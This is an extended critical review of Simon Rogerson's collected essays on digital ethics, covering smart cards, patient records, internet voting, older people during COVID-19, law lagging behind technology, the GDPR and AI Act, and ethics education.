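The other Product chapters deal with systems whose purpose is clear from the start. Chapter 12, from 1998, is about smart cards, which carry a chip that stores and processes data. Its headings include electronic purses, benefit cards, the role of government, social benefits and social costs. The underlying claim appears to be that convenience alone does not justify a card. For example, a benefit card might save a disabled passenger from carrying documents but also show every bus driver that the passenger receives benefits. By 2020, Rogerson was listing contactless payment among the technologies so common that people no longer notice them.

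In Chapter 13, from 2001, Rogerson argues that the patient's right to informed consent should normally outweigh the other principles governing electronic patient records. This gives one value priority, which his general framework of process and product does not. Patients who fear exposure may stop telling their doctor everything relevant, which harms their treatment as well as their trust. Hard cases remain, since an unconscious patient cannot consent and research into disease suffers if many people withhold their records. *Ethical questions must be considered for electronic health records* gives some support to the concern with trust. It reports that critics named a failure to think about ethics and values as a key factor in the failure of the UK's health record system, although guidelines were available. Australia later introduced records that gave patients more control over their information.

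In chapter 15, from 2018, Rogerson considers what it means for a person to exist online. He discusses avatars and personal data under the heading of digital beings, and ends with a section on a new vocabulary. The chapter develops his 1995 idea of official records as "digital icons". New words would be useful if they distinguished the online self that a person chooses from the one that others compile, because someone can redesign an avatar in minutes but may not know about a mistake in their credit file.

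The title of Chapter 14, *Internet Voting – Well at Least It's "Modern"* (2003), mocks British policy. Wilks-Heeg (2009) describes how the government promoted new voting methods on the grounds that elections needed to modernise and that convenience would raise turnout. Rogerson's chapter covers the May 2002 pilots, website-blocking attacks, malicious software, the digital divide, and the common view that people who can bank online should be able to vote online. Banking is a weak comparison because a bank can show customers every transaction and refund a mistake, while a secret ballot prevents officials from showing who cast which vote. The NSW Electoral Commission's *International experiences of electronic voting and their implications for New South Wales* (2009) found that most countries still used paper for binding elections, but counted Switzerland and Estonia, where ordinary citizens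 could vote online, among the successful shifts to electronic voting.

### Older people during COVID-19

A voter without a computer can still go to a polling station, but during the pandemic many similar offline alternatives to online services closed. Older people, who were most at risk from the virus, were also among those least likely to be online. Chapter 18, *Grey digital outcasts and COVID-19*, examines what governments and others did, or failed to do, for older people in the UK, Australia, China, Hong Kong, India, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and the United States.

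Rogerson draws his evidence from published papers and articles, newspapers, television broadcasts, blogs and a qualitative survey. He looks for themes common to the ten places and derives guiding principles from those themes as a foundation for a global response. He calls the approach heuristic, meaning it relies more on practical judgement than on a fixed procedure for choosing and weighing evidence.

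Relying on news reports was a sensible way to work quickly in an emergency, but it limits the conclusions. Newspapers and broadcasters prefer striking cases and cover some countries far more thoroughly than others. The study can therefore show that a problem occurred somewhere, but not how common it was or whether Italy handled it better than Japan. It also cannot show whether older people went online as the pandemic continued, because its evidence is from 2020. A principle may be sound without such figures, but a government needs them to decide how much to spend on it.

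Age UK (2021) reported that 42% of people aged 75 and over in England did not use the internet. About a quarter of the age group were using it more than before the pandemic, and 9% were using it less. Most of the increase came from people who were already regular users. In *Nearly two million over-75s in England are still digitally excluded* (2021), Age UK warned that moving services online could leave millions of older people "high and dry". These findings support Rogerson's concern and count against the hope that the crisis alone would bring everyone online.

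Rogerson warned of an "underclass of digital outcasts", a phrase that SCVO's *Digital Ethics report* (2024) quotes. "Outcasts" suggests people whom society has pushed out, which does not describe all older non-users. Only 15% of the non-users over 75 in Age UK's figures said they would like to use the internet more. Alexopoulou (2020), in *The portrait of older people as (non) users of digital technologies*, found several kinds of older non-user in the research literature, including people who fear technology, people who need help and "want-nots". Seifert and Cotten (2020), in *A Double Burden of Exclusion?*, include people who choose to stay offline alongside those who lack a device, a connection or experience. Their "double burden" falls on frail older adults, many of them in care homes, who were offline and whom the pandemic also cut off from company.

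Some of the want-nots may have given up on going online because they expected to find it too difficult. Others don't want to, and they depend on banks and councils continuing to pay for telephone lines and counters that fewer people use. Even people who do go online can have trouble. In *Life after lockdown*, Morrison, Nicholson and colleagues surveyed 93 people aged 50 and over and interviewed nine, and found them struggling with new digital services after the lockdowns had ended, though the sample is small.

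## Slow law, wider education and the book's reception

Rogerson expects law to come late, so it may not keep open the counters and telephone lines that some older people rely on. In 2014 he argued that technology develops faster than both ethical debate and legislation. By 2020 he had concluded that everybody needs an education in digital ethics, including people who will never work in computing.

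### Why law lags behind technology

In chapter 23, from 2014, Rogerson draws five timelines, one above another. Ethics and social norms change very slowly, and existing law gives them practical form. A new technology passes quickly through three generations. People usually notice its ethical problems only after the first generation is in use, and the third may be in use by the time the debate ends. New law takes longer still, and until it arrives, the technology operates in what Rogerson calls a "policy vacuum".

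His example is data protection:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1951 | The first business computer restocks the Lyons tea shops, using data that is local and impersonal |
| 1972 | Businesses commonly process data about people |
| September 1980 | The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, publishes privacy guidelines |
| October 1995 | The European Union issues its data protection directive |
| March 2000 | The British act implementing the directive comes into force, with some provisions delayed until 2007 |

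The directive came 15 years after the guidelines, and the British act more than 19 years after them. Rogerson says that for some 15 to 20 years individuals could rely only on the trustworthiness of the people supplying the technology. This overstates the gap, because he leaves out Britain's Data Protection Act of 1984, which gave people a right to see computer records about themselves. For Britain, his later dates show how long it took to replace that weaker law.

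Rogerson means trust between vendors of hardware and software, developers, and recipients, who include the general public as well as clients and users. He borrows a definition in which one party trusts another to do a particular thing, believing that the other has both the competence and the motivation to do it. A customer might therefore trust a firm to maintain its old software but not to write anything new. The definition helps to distinguish mistakes about competence from mistakes about motivation, such as the one Volkswagen's customers made.

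But trust protects people only if they can judge the supplier and go elsewhere. In De Montfort University's *DMU expert on the five big issues facing digital technology*, Rogerson discusses Horizon, an accounting system that the British Post Office installed in 1999. Its faults produced false shortfalls, and the Post Office blamed the people running its branches, hundreds of whom were convicted. Rogerson thinks virtuous action by those who developed, maintained and managed the system could have prevented this. He may be right, but the branch managers had to use Horizon whether they trusted it or not. A lack of law was not the main problem either, since the courts relied on the system's figures.

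### Two later tests

In his 2014 paper, Rogerson doubted that the General Data Protection Regulation, which the European Commission had published in draft in January 2012, would deal with the ethical problems of big data. Even if it did, he expected it to take many years. The regulation applied from May 2018, a little over six years after the draft. He was right that there would be a wait, though it was much shorter than the one in his historical example.

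His doubt about big data is harder to judge. The regulation limits the reuse of personal data and gives people some rights over decisions made entirely by machines, but companies still collect personal data on an enormous scale.

The regulation is also evidence against Rogerson's stronger claim in chapter 26 that controls agreed after several generations of technology are likely to be ineffective. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority used the regulation against the company. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy for about a month and restored it with new privacy notices and controls. Because the regulation covers personal data in general, it could be applied to ChatGPT, a product nobody had in mind in 2012.

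In the same chapter, from 2020, Rogerson says the pattern seems to be repeating with AI, as competing opinions and vested interests prolong the debate "whilst AI marches onwards". The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating the act, and they added rules for general-purpose models like the one behind it. The act came into force in August 2024, its first bans applied from February 2025, and the duties for makers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. Rogerson was right that the law would come after the technology, but binding AI law did arrive within about five years of his remark, though these dates don't show how well it works.

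The idea of a policy vacuum goes back to the philosopher James Moor, who argued in 1985 that a computer revolution would leave society without policies for new uses of the technology. David Horner thinks such talk has constrained computer ethics by making technological change seem irresistible and drawing attention away from mature technologies still in use. He cites the historian David Edgerton's point that the world has made many more bicycles than cars each year since the late 1960s. He also argues that the internet's designers chose to make it open and could have chosen otherwise.

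Horizon supports Horner's argument, because the accounting system was installed in 1999 and went on doing harm long after it was no longer new. Rogerson partly agrees with Horner. In the 2020 paper, he quotes Deborah Johnson's view that computing gives old moral problems new features, and concludes that there is much to learn from history.

### Forecasts from 1998, 2004 and 2015

The Future part of *The Evolving Landscape of Ethical Digital Technology* opens with *E.Society – Panacea or Apocalypse?* (1998), a six-page paper. Its headings place the Millennium Bug under things that can go wrong, and identity, culture and conversation under "People Matter". The main claim appears to be that an electronic society will go badly if it neglects people. The bug caused few serious failures in 2000, but organisations had spent heavily on repairs, so that outcome doesn't show whether the warnings were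 excessive. The concern with identity stayed relevant longer, and Rogerson returned to it twenty years later in the chapter on digital existence.

The 2004 paper, *The Virtual World*, is about services that reach the whole world but still have to suit local people. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Rogerson saw society becoming more dependent on such services and argued that life on the internet adds a new dimension to the person. The growing dependence is now obvious. The tension between global and local has also lasted, as in the Italian case, where a national regulator objected to a product that an American company was offering worldwide.

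Rogerson (2015), in *Future vision*, is gloomier. He says people have learned "very little" about creating and applying technology since the first ETHICOMP, and that universities, industry and government have worked together very little on its wider effects. He sees plenty of observation and analysis, but says widespread practical action "remains elusive".

Rogerson's first piece of evidence is a 2014 issue of the BCS magazine *ITNOW* devoted to ethics, which he calls a litmus test and found disappointing. One contributor urged IT professionals to consider the wider consequences of their work, as Rogerson had in 1995, and nobody mentioned earlier BCS work such as DIODE. He is right to complain about the missing history, but one magazine issue is a small sample. The contributors could also reply that different readers need to hear the same message, which is how Rogerson defends the repetition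 in his own book.

Rogerson then reviews the final reports of four EU-funded research projects. He finds that only ETICA had some immediate impact beyond research, through policymaking, and that the four made little use of earlier projects. According to his CV, he had worked on two of the four, including ETICA, so he had inside knowledge but also a stake in the result. Final reports also come too early to show whether practitioners later took up a project's methods.

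Rogerson's account of the decline is not quite consistent either. In 2014 he wondered whether interest in ethics had faded because fewer IT failures were making headlines. A year later he described three of the "many headline-grabbing failures of recent years", including the abandoned upgrade of England's health service computers, which cost around £10 billion.

*Future vision* ends with a seven-point plan. The first steps are to review funded projects and find the organisations and individuals already doing good work. Later steps are to connect them in a network, develop a new vision that industry and government will accept, and challenge complacency. Rogerson leaves this to millennials, whom he expected to make up half the workforce within five years. In 2019 he put the share at around half, but that figure also included the generation after them.

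Rogerson correctly expected more demand for flexible working, though the pandemic probably did more to cause it than one generation's attitudes. There is less reason to think that millennials would make technology more ethical. His evidence, from a report by the telecoms company Ericsson, is that they are at ease with technology and impatient with inefficient systems, but people can have both qualities and still not care whom an efficient system harms.

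The book's last chapter, *Landscape for the Future*, summarises the main messages and continues the same idea of handing over by including contributions from younger academics.

### From students to everyone

The Education part begins with training for future professionals. Besides the SoDIS exercise with the invented chemical company, Rogerson had students read real invitations to tender for IT systems, list the ethical issues and sort them into process and product. They also applied the Software Engineering Code to a case, and the tutor finished with five questions:

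- Who is affected by your work?
- Are others being treated with respect?
- How would the public view your decisions?
- How will the least empowered be affected?
- Are your acts worthy of the model computing professional?

The questions come from different ethical theories, and together they make a usable checklist. In formal debates, students argued whether it is acceptable to force online services on people who prefer to deal with government offline. Rogerson thinks lectures by philosophers on the finer points of theory only make technical students more resistant to the subject. As evidence that his students care, he mentions former students who contacted him about whistleblowing or told him how the course had shaped their working lives. These examples are encouraging but may not be typical, since students who forgot the course had little reason to contact him.

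By 2020 Rogerson thought that teaching professionals was nowhere near enough. In *Start a Revolution in Your Head!*, he cites a 2018 survey by the market research firm IDC, which counted 18 million professional software developers and 4.3 million hobbyists. He puts the combined membership of four leading bodies at 3.09% of the total. The four bodies are the ACM, the Australian Computer Society, BCS and IFIP (the International Federation for Information Processing).

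18,000,000 + 4,300,000 = 22,300,000 developers

3.09% of 22,300,000 ≈ 689,000 members

That leaves about 97%, as he says. The arithmetic works, but he doesn't give the membership of each body, and the total is doubtful. IFIP (2003) describes itself as an umbrella organisation for societies, so including their members could count some people twice. Some members of these bodies are also not developers. But the list leaves out the IEEE Computer Society, one of the two bodies that adopted the Software Engineering Code. About 3% is therefore a rough upper limit on the share of developers who belong to these four bodies, and the share for all professional bodies could be higher.

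Rogerson infers from this that professional bodies have little influence on the other 97%. Membership is a poor measure of influence. As he noted in 2015, these bodies often require a degree to cover ethics before they will accredit it, so graduates who never join can still learn about a code. An employer can also adopt a code for its whole staff. But a member may never have read the code, and Rogerson warns that some universities cover ethics only superficially to gain accreditation. A better test would be to ask developers whether they know a code and whether it has ever changed what they did.

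Rogerson (2019) had presented the figure more cautiously in *Editorial*, a short essay in the journal he edited. There he admits that the calculation assumes nobody belongs to two bodies, and that the argument ignores "the nature and importance of the systems developed" and who develops them. He dropped both caveats from the 2020 paper. The second matters a great deal because, although both papers mention a ten-year-old app developer, professionals built the systems at Volkswagen, Tesla and the Post Office.

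A better argument for wider education is that outsiders have to judge systems they did not build. This is true however many developers belong to a professional society. If more jurors and lawyers had known that accounting software can show a shortfall that doesn't exist, the Post Office might have found it harder to win convictions using Horizon's figures.

### Museums, history, thought experiments and poetry

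Rogerson calls the 2020 paper "a viewpoint rather than grounded in research". It proposes four ways to reach the public, and he reports no trials of them.

The most detailed proposal is for an exhibit that science museums around the world could share. Visitors would hear imagined conversations, such as one between Charles Babbage and Ada Lovelace about driverless cars that make moral decisions. Visitors would also choose a way out of a dilemma, see the likely outcome and compare their choice with other people's. They could also rate news stories about technology. Outside the museum, codes on cash machines and security cameras would link a passer-by's phone to information about the ethical issues. The codes are appealing because they would reach people where they use the technology, but banks would have to put up notices about the drawbacks of their own machines.

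For the history route, Rogerson wants to put the ETHICOMP archive online. The archive, which he held himself in 2020 and nobody else could access, includes 18 oral histories from around 25 people. The third route is thought experiments like the ones about genocide. The fourth is poetry, and his example is a set of haiku that runs from the first computers through robots to AI and ends with the word "Armageddon!" He suggests that pupils aged 11 to 18 write poems about technology and discuss them with visitors at a public exhibition. Writing a poem could well make a teenager think about who loses from a new system, but it seems less likely to teach anyone how to investigate one.

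To connect the four, he proposes adding ethics and responsibility to STEAM, an approach to schooling that combines science, technology, engineering, the arts and mathematics.

Rogerson contrasts all this with Embedded EthiCS, a Harvard programme in which philosophers help to teach ethics inside ordinary computing courses. He calls the approach unimaginative, accuses Harvard of "reinventing the wheel", and says that its 2019 article offers little new insight and ignores some 40 years of experience. The complaint about history may be justified, but an unoriginal course can still teach well. Rogerson cites no results from Harvard's classrooms and has none of his own for comparison. The programme also resembles his advice that developers build ethics into work they already have to do.

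### Reception

The most prominent praise for the book comes from Chuck Huff, a professor of social psychology at Saint Olaf College in Minnesota. On the publisher's page, Huff credits Rogerson with much of the attention that governments, universities and professional organisations now give to the ethics of technology. The praise may come from the book's foreword, whose author the catalogue does not list.

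Huff is not an independent judge, since Rogerson worked on a study of moral exemplars in computing that Huff led. The claim is also large, and it is strongest for professional organisations. Rogerson helped to write the Software Engineering Code, has sat on the ACM's ethics committee since 2007 and received an award for contributing to the ACM's 2018 code. His effect on governments is much harder to trace. All of this is evidence of Rogerson's influence rather than the book's, and most of it predates the book.

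No independent review of the book has been found. PhilArchive's entry for *The Evolving Landscape of Ethical Digital Technology* lists no citations, but it's a philosophy index and could easily miss work in computing or education. Neither fact shows whether the book is good, because academic anthologies often go unreviewed and scholars who use one of its papers may cite the original publication.

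The two sequels are for wider audiences. *Ethical Digital Technology in Practice* (2022) collects Rogerson's magazine columns and blog posts, and its publisher describes it as a practical follow-up to the first book's research perspective. *Imagine!* (Rogerson, 2023) uses stories, pictures and poems, much as the 2020 paper recommended. Rogerson also organised a poetry competition about digital technology in 2022. Rogerson (2023), in *Technology Ethics*, describes an exhibition staged first at the British Science Festival and then in Buxton.

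*The Evolving Landscape of Ethical Digital Technology*, a book about making technology work for everyone, came out in paperback in October 2024. One bookseller lists the hardback at €125.10 and the e-book at €63.49, which are high prices.

Rogerson has continued to comment on AI since the trilogy. In May 2023 he told De Montfort University that AI was the latest "technological bandwagon", which suppliers and politicians were promoting with little attention to the long term. He welcomed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems and declared that the bandwagon "has been challenged!", but AI companies continued their work. FS Club's *Ethical Digital Technology* (2024), the notice for a lecture he gave that September, presents AI adoption as the latest step in a commercial and political race with little regard for society as a whole. In a January 2025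 article published by Stuff (2025), he looked to great thinkers of the past for help with AI safety, including Lovelace, whom he had wanted to put in a museum exhibit five years earlier.
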